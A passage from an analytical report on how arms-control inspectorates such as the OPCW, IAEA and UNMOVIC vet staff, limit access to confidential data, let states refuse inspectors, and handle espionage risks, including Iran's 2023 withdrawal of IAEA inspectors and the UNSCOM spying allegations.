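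South Korea must then receive at least 30 days' notice. The notice has to go out by 2 August for the engineer to open the file on the first day of work. The Secretariat keeps a register, organised by country, of staff who regularly see confidential information about each state. If the engineer later moves to a job that involves Japanese plants, Japan must receive its own 30 days' notice.

Only certain senior managers can grant access to the people they supervise, and they must confirm that the subject bears directly on the person's duties. If they can't agree whether someone needs a document, the Director-General has the last word. The requirements become stricter with the sensitivity of the material:

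| Class | What the engineer needs | Extra controls |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Access must be necessary for assigned professional duties | The Secretariat records who had access, and when |
| Protected | The permission must refer explicitly to the engineer's particular functions | The same record |
| Highly Protected | Written authority that sets the scope of access case by case | Continuous monitoring of who holds the material; a different, senior employee must normally consent before anyone copies it |

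South Korea has classified its declaration as Protected, so the engineer's job functions are enough to permit access. Suppose it reports exports of 40 tonnes to Thailand, while Thailand has declared imports of 55 tonnes from South Korea. To explain the 15-tonne difference, the engineer needs the Thai figures, and Thailand is entitled to its own notice if they are confidential. The search may then lead to an inspection report with process data that South Korea considers Highly Protected. The earlier permission does not cover this report, so a manager has to authorise access in writing. Even unclassified material from member states is strictly protected as standard practice, according to guidance on declarations from the OPCW (2008).

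The files identify plants by code as far as effective verification allows. The codes help hide a plant's identity if a colleague glances at the screen or someone finds a page left in a printer. They probably do much less to hide it from the engineer, who has to ask the South Korean government about the plant. Some scheduled chemicals come from only a few factories worldwide, so an expert might recognise a plant from its product and output alone.

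The secure system records which confidential files the engineer opens and when, and others must audit these records regularly. Staff have to log on under their own names so that nobody can act as someone else. If a South Korean process diagram turned up at a competitor, investigators could start with a list of the people who had opened it. Anyone who copies a Highly Protected document must record how many copies they make and number each one. The engineer's care with confidential files also counts in their performance appraisal.

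### Can a state block the person it is warned about?

The treaty requires the OPCW to notify a state of a "proposed clearance", but does not give the state a right to refuse it or require the Director-General to wait longer than the thirty-day notice period if the state objects. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, an official commentary on the Convention, finds an explicit right to keep certain inspectors off a state's territory, but none to bar an employee from information about the state. The notice therefore gives the state a warning but leaves the decision to the Director-General. That decision still seems to be open when the notice arrives, since the treaty calls the clearance "proposed" and thirty days would be a long time for a formality.

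States accept or refuse named inspectors through a procedure called designation, and the notice of an inspector's proposed designation also satisfies the 30-day rule. As a result, a state could refuse to let a particular inspector into its factories but have no express power to stop that person from reading about them in The Hague. The refusal would reduce what the inspector could see and remember, but the inspector might learn much of the rest from colleagues' reports if the inspector's duties gave a reason to read them.

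A warning can still be useful, because South Korea's intelligence service can use the 30 days to investigate the engineer without Chile's cooperation. If it found that the engineer had once worked under another name for a Chinese chemical company, South Korea could tell the Director-General, who could ask about it under Rule 1.2.01(c). The Director-General might then assign the file to someone else, because a displeased state can respond in other ways, such as leaving more of the sensitive material at the plant or answering the Secretariat more slowly and in less detail.

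In effect, the notice lets the state whose secrets are at stake do some of the vetting that the OPCW cannot. That state has a much stronger reason to look for problems than the candidate's own government does. But the protection is very uneven, because the United States can investigate almost anyone, while a small state with a single official working on chemical weapons may file the letter without investigating. A warning based on secret intelligence is also hard for the employee to answer, and a state could invent one to remove an analyst who had asked awkward questions. The Director-General should therefore ask for reasons and let the employee respond wherever possible. An explicit veto would remove even this safeguard, and states under suspicion would have the strongest motive to use the veto.

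The company that owns the secrets has no part in this exchange, because the OPCW sends the notice to the government and the treaty does not require the government to pass it on. A manufacturer might know that the new analyst had spent ten years with its main competitor, a fact that would mean little to a foreign ministry. National authorities could give affected firms the analyst's name and professional background and ask for comments within two weeks, although this would somewhat reduce the analyst's privacy.

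### Vetting compared with limits on access

The best-known research on insiders comes from nuclear security. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan drew ten lessons from past failures at government bodies and companies. One is that employers should not expect background checks to solve the problem. One of the guide's examples is the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, where two employees had to act together to open the vault. Robbers held the families of two bank officials hostage and forced the officials to help them steal about £26 million. A background check would not have identified either official as a risk, because neither wanted to rob the bank.

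The guide also discusses the 1984 murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, by two of her bodyguards, both Sikhs. Their motive was the army's assault on the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, less than five months earlier, so vetting done before the assault could hardly have found it.

Vetting can also fail when evidence of a problem is available. In Bunn and Sagan's later book, *Insider Threats* (2016), Jessica Stern and Ronald Schouten examine the case of Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that Ivins posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. He had described his paranoid and delusional thoughts in emails to a colleague, yet he kept his access to anthrax for years. A colleague who knew where to report the emails and a manager prepared to act on them would have mattered more than a stricter check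 at hiring.

These studies examine disasters, so they cannot show how often vetting succeeds, such as by rejecting an applicant who would have become a spy. They do show that a clean record at hiring is weak evidence of how an employee will behave ten years later, and that employers tend to relax once someone has passed. The cases concern bombs, pathogens and cash more than trade secrets, but predicting a person's future loyalty seems about as difficult in both settings.

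In the same book, Bunn and Kathryn Glynn study casinos and drug companies, drawing on interviews with security managers. Both industries screen their staff, but they also watch them closely, count their stock often and investigate small losses. Counting reveals a missing chip or pill, but someone can steal a process temperature without removing it from the file, so the OPCW may never learn of the theft. Access logs therefore protect secrets less well than counts protect pills, although they narrow the search once someone suspects a leak.

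*Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), the IAEA's guidance for governments and nuclear operators, recommends both vetting and limits on access. It advises assessing people's trustworthiness before and during employment, dividing sensitive information and duties among employees, and having two people present for critical tasks. The guidance does not measure how much each precaution helps. Its standard for nuclear plants is stricter than the one the IAEA's vacancy notice suggests for the inspectors who visit them.

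Access limits have an important advantage over vetting at the OPCW because they don't depend on judging a person's character. If an analyst can open files on only eight plants, a foreign intelligence service that recruits the analyst gets the secrets of eight plants at most. The limit helps just as much if the analyst is careless or leaks for reasons of conscience. It also treats a Chilean and a Russian alike, which an organisation of rival states can defend more easily than vetting them differently.

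The few employees who administer computer systems deserve the closest checks, because need-to-know rules do little to restrain someone who can change the permissions. Edward Snowden held a top-level American clearance when he copied secret files of the National Security Agency, and his technical work gave him access to far more than an ordinary analyst had. The OPCW's policy restricts servers and printers on the classified network to staff with suitable permissions, and requires supervision of anyone who repairs them.

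Inspectors' access to secrets is harder to limit than analysts'. The OPCW can divide an analyst's files among several people, but an inspector sees how a whole process fits together and remembers it afterwards. In its commentary, the U.S. government attributes the secrecy agreement's five-year term to a judgement that the information will have lost much of its value to outsiders by then. This is more plausible for sales figures than for production methods.

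Vetting is therefore most useful for inspectors and the people who run the secure network, because access limits do least to protect secrets from them. The OPCW could ask every finalist for these posts for police certificates from each country where they had lived in the past ten years, and ask again when it renews a contract. It could also contact former employers whom the candidate had not chosen as referees. The certificates would catch some fraudsters but very few spies. Candidates whose governments refused them a certificate for political reasons would need another way to show a clean record, such as a sworn statement backed by former colleagues. These checks would cost little because there are only about 20 recruitments a year, and they would not require any government to declare its own citizen loyal.

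## Which nationals may inspect which states?

A government can keep a named OPCW inspector out of its factories, but it cannot stop an OPCW analyst from reading its declarations in The Hague. It may refuse an inspector because of their nationality, and it does not have to give a reason. This right of refusal is easy to confuse with two rules about hiring. Eligibility rules determine whose citizens the OPCW may employ, while the principle of geographical distribution concerns the mix of nationalities across the staff. A Pakistani chemist, for example, is eligible because Pakistan has joined the Convention, and hiring one may help the OPCW recruit widely, but India can still refuse to let that chemist in.

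### Who may join the staff

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires OPCW staff to be citizens of States Parties, and Staff Regulation 4.1(b) extends this rule to people on special services agreements, which international organisations often use for consultants. The OPCW therefore cannot avoid the rule by hiring a non-member's citizen for a few weeks. Egypt and Israel have not joined the Convention, so their citizens cannot work at the OPCW. Someone with both Egyptian and French citizenship would probably qualify, since the regulation does not require all of a person's citizenships to be from member states.

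The rule reserves the jobs for nationals of countries that have accepted the ban on chemical weapons, which gives other countries a small incentive to join. It does little to protect secrets, because most governments with a strong interest in another country's military sites or chemical plants have already joined.

### Recruiting from more regions

The treaty requires "due regard" to recruiting from as many places as possible, but sets no target. In July 2023 the Executive Council set up a working group, open to all members, to find practical ways to improve geographical representation. According to the OPCW's *Report by the Chairperson of the Working Group on Geographical Representation* (2023), Chile's ambassador led five meetings that autumn, and Canada and Iran served as contact points for their regional groups. The Conference adopted the result on 30 November.

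The OPCW's *Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2023) aims mainly to attract more applicants. It sets no quotas and names no under-represented region. If any region accounts for less than 15% of the candidates for a post by the deadline, the Secretariat can extend the advertisement and alert governments to the gap. Interview panels should include members from different regional groups, and everyone who reaches the final interview should get feedback. The plan also raises the intern stipend by 20%, which matters most to people who could not otherwise afford to live in The Hague.

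The 15% threshold is strict, because an even split among the five regional groups would give each only 20% of applicants. If one group supplies more than 40%, the other four share less than 60%, so at least one must fall below 15%. The Secretariat might therefore have to extend many advertisements.

That could slow recruitment, but there was no sign of a delay in the first year. The OPCW (2025) reports that the Secretariat needed 72 working days to fill a post in 2024, down from 73 in 2023. It completed 46 recruitments in 2024, so even a successful plan would take several years to change the make-up of the staff. Each former employee who returns also takes a post that could have gone to someone from a region with few staff.

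The plan leaves merit as the main test. It affects the final choice by requiring that the file sent to the appointing official now cover geographical representation. That information could decide a close contest between two good candidates, but it does not oblige the official to appoint a weaker one.

In March 2024, the Council approved a programme for carrying out the plan and a system for monitoring it, according to the OPCW's *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2024). The Conference reviews progress every year. Members will also get a report halfway to the treaty's next major review, under a decision published by the OPCW (2023).

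Some members still want faster progress. In its statement to the 2025 Conference, *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation*, India called for further improvement and offered to help train potential candidates from other countries. Training would help if too few people in a region have the right experience, while advertising jobs for longer helps only if qualified people there have not heard about them.

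According to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025), the Director-General reports on staff composition every year, and the Council noted the 2025 edition without recording any discussion of it.

### The IAEA's staff by region

The IAEA's biennial report *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counts 1,136 regular professional staff on 1 June 2025, with another 199 posts vacant. These staff come from 108 of the agency's 180 member states, so 72 members have no citizen in a regular professional post.

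| Region | Share of regular professional staff | Shortfall against the region's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 33.1% | None |
| Eastern Europe | 17.3% | None |
| Africa | 11.5% | None |
| North America | 11.0% | 31 people |
| Far East | 8.0% | 52 people |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.7% | None |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7.2% | None |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 4.3% | None |

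Half of the IAEA's staff are European, but the agency counts only the Far East and North America as under-represented because it compares each region's staff with its contributions to the budget. The Far East has about 91 professionals and would need about 143 to match its contributions. Latin America has slightly fewer professionals but no shortfall, since it pays much less. The IAEA's Statute supports this method because it requires the agency to consider members' contributions as well as wide recruitment. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governs the OPCW, mentions only wide recruitment, so a poor region with few staff has stronger grounds for complaint there than at the IAEA.

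The United States has the most professionals at the IAEA, with 98, followed by France with 69. Austria, where the agency has its headquarters, has 62, and Japan has 21. These figures cover all professional staff, including scientists and managers who do not carry out inspections, so the mix of nationalities among inspectors may differ.

People from developing countries hold 34.9% of the posts, up from 32.4% two years earlier. They submitted 53.8% of the applications for professional jobs and received 46.3% of the new appointments. People from 173 of the agency's 180 members applied, but about 90% of the applications from developing countries came from only 44 of those countries.

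The IAEA's funding of outreach may make this worse. Its recruiters visit a country, or meet candidates online, mostly when the country's government invites them and covers the cost. In the two years to June 2025 they reached 15 countries, including Germany, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland, but none in Africa or Latin America. An inspectorate that wants candidates from poorer countries would do better to pay for this outreach itself.

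### How a state refuses an OPCW inspector

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* set out the designation process that inspectors must go through before they can work in a country.

Suppose the OPCW hires a Pakistani engineer as an inspector. The Secretariat sends every member the engineer's name, nationality, rank, qualifications and professional experience. India must acknowledge the letter immediately, and then has 30 days to object in writing. If it does not object, the engineer counts as accepted. Within the same 30 days, India must also issue a multiple-entry visa valid for at least two years, so it cannot accept the engineer and then delay the visa.

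If India objects, the engineer may not take part in inspections on Indian territory or anywhere else under Indian control. The engineer keeps the job and can still inspect plants in Brazil or Japan. If the Secretariat needs more names, it may propose other people to India.

India may also object to an inspector it has already accepted. It can do so at any time, even after years of visits, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the Secretariat receives it. Once the OPCW has notified India of an inspection, India may not try to remove anyone named on the team. A government therefore cannot wait to see who is coming and then remove the inspector most likely to notice something.

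If a country has a facility, such as a military base, on another country's territory, both countries must have accepted the inspectors.

Only the government can object, so a company that is worried about an inspector has to persuade its government to act.

Refusals could leave the OPCW with too few people to inspect a country properly. The treaty requires each state to accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation and absences. If the Director-General thinks refusals are preventing this, he or she must refer the matter to the Executive Council. The designation rules do not specify how many inspectors are enough or what the Council should do about a state that refuses too many. A government that rejected five specialists one at a time over several years might never face a clear ruling on whether it had refused too many.

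There is a good case for letting states refuse inspectors without explanation. A government may have secret evidence that an inspector works for a foreign intelligence service, and explaining the refusal might expose its source. Requiring reasons could also lead to public accusations that inspectors had no means of answering. The disadvantage is that the record doesn't show whether a state refused an inspector as a suspected spy or for being too good at the job.

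### When one state accuses another

A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, and the inspected state may learn the location only 12 hours before the team arrives. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* limits these inspections to inspectors whom the Director-General has specially selected from the routine inspectors and who have been designated again for this purpose.

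For challenge inspections, the treaty also bars outright any citizen of the accusing state or the inspected state from joining the team. If Japan requested an inspection in China, the Director-General could send neither Japanese nor Chinese inspectors. The designation rules for routine inspections contain no such ban.

The ban excludes nationals of the governments with the most at stake in the result, but not nationals of their allies. In the Japanese example, an American could still take part unless China had already refused that person. The accusing state can also name an observer in its request. Japan's observer would represent Japan openly, which is probably safer than having an inspector whom China suspects of secretly doing so.

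At the most sensitive sites, the inspected state can negotiate to admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. China might accept this for a missile workshop if the inspector came from a country that makes no missiles. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 28 years, so there is no evidence of how well the ban or the negotiations would work in a dispute.

### Refusal under IAEA rules

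The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which most countries without nuclear weapons have signed in some form, also lets a state choose among inspectors. The agreement gives the agency less protection than the OPCW has.

| Step | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The Secretariat sends its list of inspectors to all members | The Director General proposes each inspector to the state concerned |
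| No reply | Counts as acceptance after 30 days | The state should answer within 30 days; under the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement on wider access, silence counts as acceptance after three months |
| Later objection | Takes effect after 30 days and cannot alter the team for an inspection of which the state already has notice | The agency withdraws the designation immediately |
| Refusals that obstruct inspections | The Director-General refers the problem to the Executive Council | The Director General refers repeated refusals to the Board of Governors |

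If relations break down and a state objects to an experienced inspector, the OPCW would have a month to send that inspector on one last visit, or to have them brief a replacement who could still enter the country. But an IAEA inspector may lose access on the day the state objects.

### Iran's removal of experienced inspectors

Iran used this right in September 2023, when it was enriching uranium almost to weapons grade and the IAEA was trying to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 13 September more than 60 countries demanded that Iran answer the agency's questions, and a day later the United States, Britain, France and Germany threatened a new IAEA resolution against it, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Withdraws Designation Of Three IAEA Nuclear Inspectors In Move Condemned*.

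On 16 September 2023, Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing the designation of several inspectors. It had removed another experienced inspector shortly before. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. The removed inspectors included experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" who had been working at Iran's enrichment plants.

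The IAEA did not publish the nationalities of the inspectors Iran removed. According to RFE/RL, a diplomat in Vienna told Reuters that Iran had removed all the German and French inspectors and that the team already had no Americans or Britons. If this is right, the team had no inspectors left from the four countries whose governments had threatened the resolution.

Iran's explanation supports the same conclusion. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, blamed the four governments for their "misuse" of the agency's Board "for their own political purposes", according to Axios' *IAEA*. In his reported comments, he did not accuse the inspectors of leaking secrets or doing their work badly. Iran was using the inspectors to punish their governments, even though IAEA inspectors promise to take no instructions from those governments.

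Grossi accepted that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the withdrawal, but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented" and asked Iran to reconsider. Three days later, in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), the four Western governments demanded that Iran reverse the decision immediately. They promised to respond once Grossi had reported on the damage, but none of this compelled Iran to take the inspectors back.

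The agency could propose replacements, but the choice was limited. Citizens of the four Western countries hold 257 of the IAEA's 1,136 regular professional posts, or about 23%. Their share of enrichment experts is probably higher, because few countries enrich uranium on a commercial scale and people usually learn the technology by working in the industry. A state that refuses a few nationalities can therefore do much more damage than one would expect from the number of inspectors it excludes.

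Iran later used the inspectors in bargaining. In November 2024, as the Western governments prepared another resolution, it agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, according to Iran International's *Iran threatens 'decisive' response against nuclear censure at IAEA* (2024). It also offered to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The offer on inspectors was weak because Iran promised only to consider them and, if it accepted them, could still have withdrawn their designation at any time.

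In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September to resume it. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that after UN Security Council sanctions came back into force later that month, Iran said it would suspend the agreement. Inspectors had been able to visit two sites that the attackers had not targeted, the Bushehr power reactor and a research reactor in Tehran. But the Cairo agreement set no dates for visits to the bombed sites, and nobody outside Iran could check what had happened to about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By then the inspectors' nationality mattered much less than whether Iran would admit anyone to those sites.

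Iran has also accused inspectors of leaking. In 2010 it barred two, alleging that they had disclosed false information about its nuclear work before the IAEA reported on it. The agency said it had full confidence in both. Around the time of the 2025 strikes, Iranian officials alleged that information from the agency had reached Israel.

Such accusations are hard to judge because many people besides the inspectors see the results of an inspection. In November 2024, for example, Reuters cited a confidential IAEA report that Iran was preparing to cap its stock of uranium enriched to 60% at around 185 kilograms, according to Iran International. The agency sends these reports to the governments on its Board, so the source could have been a diplomat who had never visited Iran. Iran's information could therefore leak in this way even if it refused every Western inspector.

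### Do mixed teams protect secrets?

Supporters of mixed teams argue that inspectors of different nationalities watch each other. If a Brazilian, a Pole and a Korean visit a plant together, none of them can easily photograph a control panel or change a sample record without another noticing. It would also be harder to coerce the team by taking their families hostage, as the Northern Bank robbers did to bank employees, if the families lived in three different countries. But the Polish inspector cannot tell whether the Korean is memorising a reactor temperature to include it in the report or to pass it to a company in Seoul.

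The argument against mixed teams is that they give more governments a possible route to the secrets. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of having recruited at least one of its own citizens on a team, and that these chances are independent. With four inspectors from one country, the chance that the team includes a spy is 2%. With four inspectors from four countries it is

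1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

The mixed team is almost four times as likely to leak to somebody. But a government that controlled every member of a single-nationality team could decide what the report said, with no colleague from another country to object. Mixed teams seem better at protecting the findings than the secrets, because one spy can steal a production method, while falsifying a report usually takes more than one.

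The calculation overstates the importance of nationality, because intelligence services also recruit foreigners, as Russia did with Herman Simm in Estonia. A team without Russians could still include someone recruited by Russian intelligence.

The OPCW's records do not settle the question because they do not show the nationality of those responsible for confidentiality breaches. The OPCW counted 14 breaches in 2022, 26 in 2023 and 23 in 2024, with about one in each of the last two years falling into the most serious category. Some incidents began when governments sent confidential information to the Secretariat insecurely, and these became less common after the OPCW trained national officials. Much of the recorded problem may therefore be carelessness, which has little to do with nationality, but the figures would not include successful spying.

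Better, though indirect, evidence suggests that mixed staffs make inspections more acceptable to governments. OPCW members spent months negotiating the Action Plan and review it every year, so they must care who works there. The IAEA's professional staff includes 44 Russians and 12 Ukrainians, 37 Indians and nine Pakistanis, and seven Iranians and one Israeli. Enemy governments evidently prefer sharing the agency to leaving it to their rivals. A staff drawn only from allied countries would probably be easier to vet, but states outside the alliance would have little reason to admit its inspectors.

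Iran's case shows the limits of wide recruitment. The IAEA already had a mixed staff, and Iran removed the nationalities it objected to. Wide recruitment would give better protection if it extended to the rarest skills. If the IAEA had trained enrichment specialists from South Africa, Argentina and Indonesia, for instance, Iran could not have removed so much expertise by refusing two European nationalities. An inspectorate should check the mix of nationalities within each specialism as well as across the whole staff. It could also require the Director-General to report to the governing body whenever a state's refusals exclude more than a fifth of the inspectors in any one specialism. The state could still keep its reasons secret, but it would have to defend the effect of its refusals before the other members.

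## May inspectors come from, or go to, a government or a company?

An inspector can be tied to a government by a job as well as by citizenship. From 1991, the UN's first inspectorate in Iraq, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), relied mainly on secondment, in which governments lend their employees and often go on paying them. In December 1999, after reports that the United States had spied through UNSCOM, the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants, according to the organisational plan (United Nations, 2000).

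### Borrowed experts in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, UNSCOM had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, expected Iraq to give up its weapons quickly so that it could sell oil again. In *Shifting Priorities*, a 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, he explains that UNSCOM borrowed staff because nobody wanted to create a permanent bureaucracy.

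UNSCOM could also bring in people with rare skills for as long as it needed them. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), Ekeus describes hiring an expert from Scotland Yard because his scientists had no training in cross-examination. He also had to prepare divers to recover missile guidance equipment that Iraq had thrown into the Tigris. A permanent inspectorate could hardly justify keeping divers on staff.

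With its borrowed experts, UNSCOM supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agent, according to *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), the report of a UN panel on the future of inspections in Iraq.

Each expert signed a contract promising to report only to Ekeus and to take no instructions from a government. A government that wanted information had to ask Ekeus, and he removed sensitive details, such as the names of companies that had exported to Iraq, before sharing a report. He thought most experts kept their promise but accepted that some might have talked. He also worried that warnings of inspections were reaching Iraq, so he told only the mission planner and the operations officer where a team would go next. The inspectors found out after they arrived in Iraq.

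Arms Control Today quotes Ekeus as saying that these contracts imposed the same obligations as those of other UN field staff. But the contracts could not change who paid the experts or who would decide their next promotion. A chemist on loan from a defence ministry would normally expect to return to it, and managers there might be keen to learn what the chemist had found out about Iraq.

### Spying through UNSCOM

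In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence about Iraq from UN inspectors, as the press had alleged (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). They called the intelligence a by-product of the inspections and denied the further allegation that the United States and the inspectors had worked together to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security units as part of an effort to overthrow him.

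Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the Clinton administration also confirmed it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from the Iraqi security services. UNSCOM had a reason to want such messages, since Iraq was bugging the inspectors and moving evidence out of their way. Ekeus told the Yale-UN Oral History that UNSCOM had run its own multinational listening operation, led by a country other than the United States.

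On 2 March 1999, the Washington Post reported a more serious allegation, that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas allegedly picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. If the report was right, the United States had used UNSCOM, without its knowledge, to collect military intelligence unrelated to banned weapons.

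The White House did not confirm this. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that its spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had kept this from UNSCOM. He said everything the United States did was "to support UNSCOM". UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Ekeus and his successor, Richard Butler, all denied knowing of such an operation.

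In April 2000 Ekeus said he did not know whether anyone had run an undercover operation inside UNSCOM, but that doing so would have been "stupid beyond belief". He later accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspection teams for their own purposes, including tracking Saddam Hussein's movements, according to the Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*.

Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, thought some colleagues had probably spied for their governments. The NZ Herald reported that he recalled one who made too many copies of documents and others who visited their embassies at night. These recollections are weaker evidence, because an inspector might visit an embassy for innocent reasons.

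The United States clearly obtained intelligence through UNSCOM. It is less certain that the United States deceived UNSCOM's leaders, because the Post relied on unnamed officials and unidentified documents. In *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, Squassoni (2003) says that some Iraqi complaints about intelligence gathering by inspectors were substantiated, but does not specify which.

The alleged antennas also show a limit of staffing rules, because a government could have hidden a listening device in equipment it supplied even if every inspector had been a loyal UN employee. An inspectorate therefore needs to buy its own equipment, or at least have its own engineers take donated equipment apart. Amorim's panel recommended procuring monitoring technology independently.

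### What Blix changed

The panel also recommended hiring more UN employees and limiting the use of "cost-free" staff, whose governments pay them. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so its proposals were not simply an attack on UNSCOM.

Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman in March 2000. Under his plan, the UN would pay the staff, and Article 100 of the UN Charter would bar them from taking instructions from governments. UNMOVIC could call on outside specialists from a roster, but only after training them and giving them UN contracts. It could still use cost-free experts in special circumstances if Blix expressly approved.

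In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, Blix said of inspectors who secretly kept a second employer, "I will throw them out." UNSCOM's teams had stopped for briefings at an American base in Bahrain on their way in and out of Iraq, but UNMOVIC used a transit base in Cyprus.

Blix still wanted intelligence from governments, because defectors went to them and not to the UN. He planned to have one specialist receive and assess it, and only Blix and the specialist would have a right to see it. The government that supplied the information would decide whether inspectors could use it, and UNMOVIC would give nothing in return.

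Even this arrangement could not be entirely one-way, since Blix accepted that UNMOVIC might have to tell intelligence agencies what interested it. If it asked an agency about a particular factory, for example, the agency would learn that the inspectors suspected it. Having one person handle these requests at least let UNMOVIC control how much they revealed.

### Did the new rules cost skill and intelligence?

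Critics thought UNMOVIC would struggle to attract the best people. Squassoni reports that a weapons scientist might not give up seniority and benefits at home for a short UN job with no career path. Critics also expected governments to share less intelligence if they got none back.

The first concern depends on how much specialist knowledge an inspector needs. Nikita Smidovich, who ran UNMOVIC's training after working for UNSCOM, argued that inspectors did not have to be weapons experts if they could spot departures from normal practice. Other former inspectors thought they needed to understand production methods well, especially at factories that could make both civilian and military products. Both views may be right for different members of a team, but at least one member has to know what normal production looks like.

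UNMOVIC lacked experienced people when it began, but the new employment rules were not the main cause. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, most of them after inspections collapsed at the end of 1998. Blix refused to transfer the rest automatically and made them compete with outside candidates. He wanted to keep some institutional memory, although some governments wanted an entirely new staff.

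Inspections resumed in November 2002. By mid-March 2003, UNMOVIC and the IAEA had carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites, so the rules did not prevent a large operation. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but neither did the search after the American-led invasion, so the failure to find them does not suggest a lack of skill. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991.

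The evidence for the second concern is better. UNMOVIC and the IAEA complained early on that the United States had not given them information they could act on. On 9 January 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell said his government had begun sharing significant intelligence a few days earlier, but was still withholding sensitive material. One tip led inspectors to documents on uranium enrichment in a private home, while others led to nothing. Blix said in March that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

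It is hard to know how much of this reluctance came from the ban on giving intelligence in return. The United States may also have wanted to protect its sources, and some of the weapons it wanted inspectors to find did not exist. UNSCOM had received more help from intelligence agencies, but its links with them gave Iraq and Russia a strong argument against letting it continue, and inspectors can make little use of intelligence once they lose access to the country.

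The new rules also left a large gap, because some American personnel were reportedly able to take leave from government jobs, work for UNMOVIC and keep their benefits. They had UN contracts and UN pay but still expected to return to the US government. This made it easier to recruit skilled people but brought back much of the divided loyalty that the rules were supposed to remove. UNMOVIC could have reduced the problem by requiring a longer wait before such people returned to intelligence or weapons work, although fewer would then have applied.

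### Loans and consultants today

The IAEA still lets governments fund some of its workers. Governments pay for its junior professional officers, who are near the start of their careers. Sixteen states, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States, have agreements to fund them, and these states paid for 57 officers in the two years to June 2025, according to the IAEA.

The IAEA also uses cost-free experts, who are usually more experienced. The arrangement is tempting when money is short, and the agency's vacant professional posts increased by 55 over the same two years as it delayed some recruitment for budget reasons. But a government that offers a free expert can influence which work gets done, even without instructing the expert. For instance, it might pay for a specialist in a rival's enrichment technology but not for someone to study its own.

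The risk of using experts on loan depends on their job. Someone who designs radiation detectors may not need to see any state's confidential data, but someone who analyses inspection results does, and a government could learn a great deal from that person after the loan ends. An inspectorate could therefore accept free help with equipment and training but pay for its own inspectors and analysts.

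Consultants are more numerous. The IAEA had 280 on 1 June 2025, up from 248 two years earlier, or about one for every four regular professionals. Each works as an individual, not as a company's representative, on a defined task with an end date. The agency has strengthened the conflict-of-interest terms in their contracts, with more emphasis on commercial advantage, and has told managers to look for conflicts when choosing consultants.

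A consultant might help write the specification for a new surveillance camera while also advising a camera manufacturer. The consultant could then favour that firm's product without revealing any secret, or tell the firm what the agency planned to buy. A contract can require consultants to declare such ties, but managers still have to check the declarations. The IAEA's staffing report does not give the number of conflicts the agency has found, so it is hard to judge how well these contract terms work.

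The CTBTO has a stronger reason to rely on outsiders. Its on-site inspections would probably be rare even once the test-ban treaty is in force, so a full-time inspectorate would have little to do. It instead trains a roster of specialists from its member states, many of whom have regular jobs in government agencies and research institutes. The treaty allows up to 40 people on an inspection team at one time, not counting extra drilling staff, and excludes nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state.

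A seismologist on the roster might return to a defence laboratory within weeks of an inspection, and managers there might ask what the team saw at a military site. Excluding nationals of the requesting and inspected states does not remove that risk, because other governments may also want the information. The CTBTO could ask each employer to promise in writing not to question its returning inspectors about confidential findings. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, but an honest inspector could cite it when refusing to answer a manager's questions.

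### Business interests at the OPCW

The OPCW's staff rules strictly limit outside money. A government cannot top up an inspector's salary without the Director-General's approval, because Regulation 1.7 treats pay from a government the same way as a gift.

| Outside tie | General rule | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a business | Forbidden if the employee's official position could help the business | None stated |
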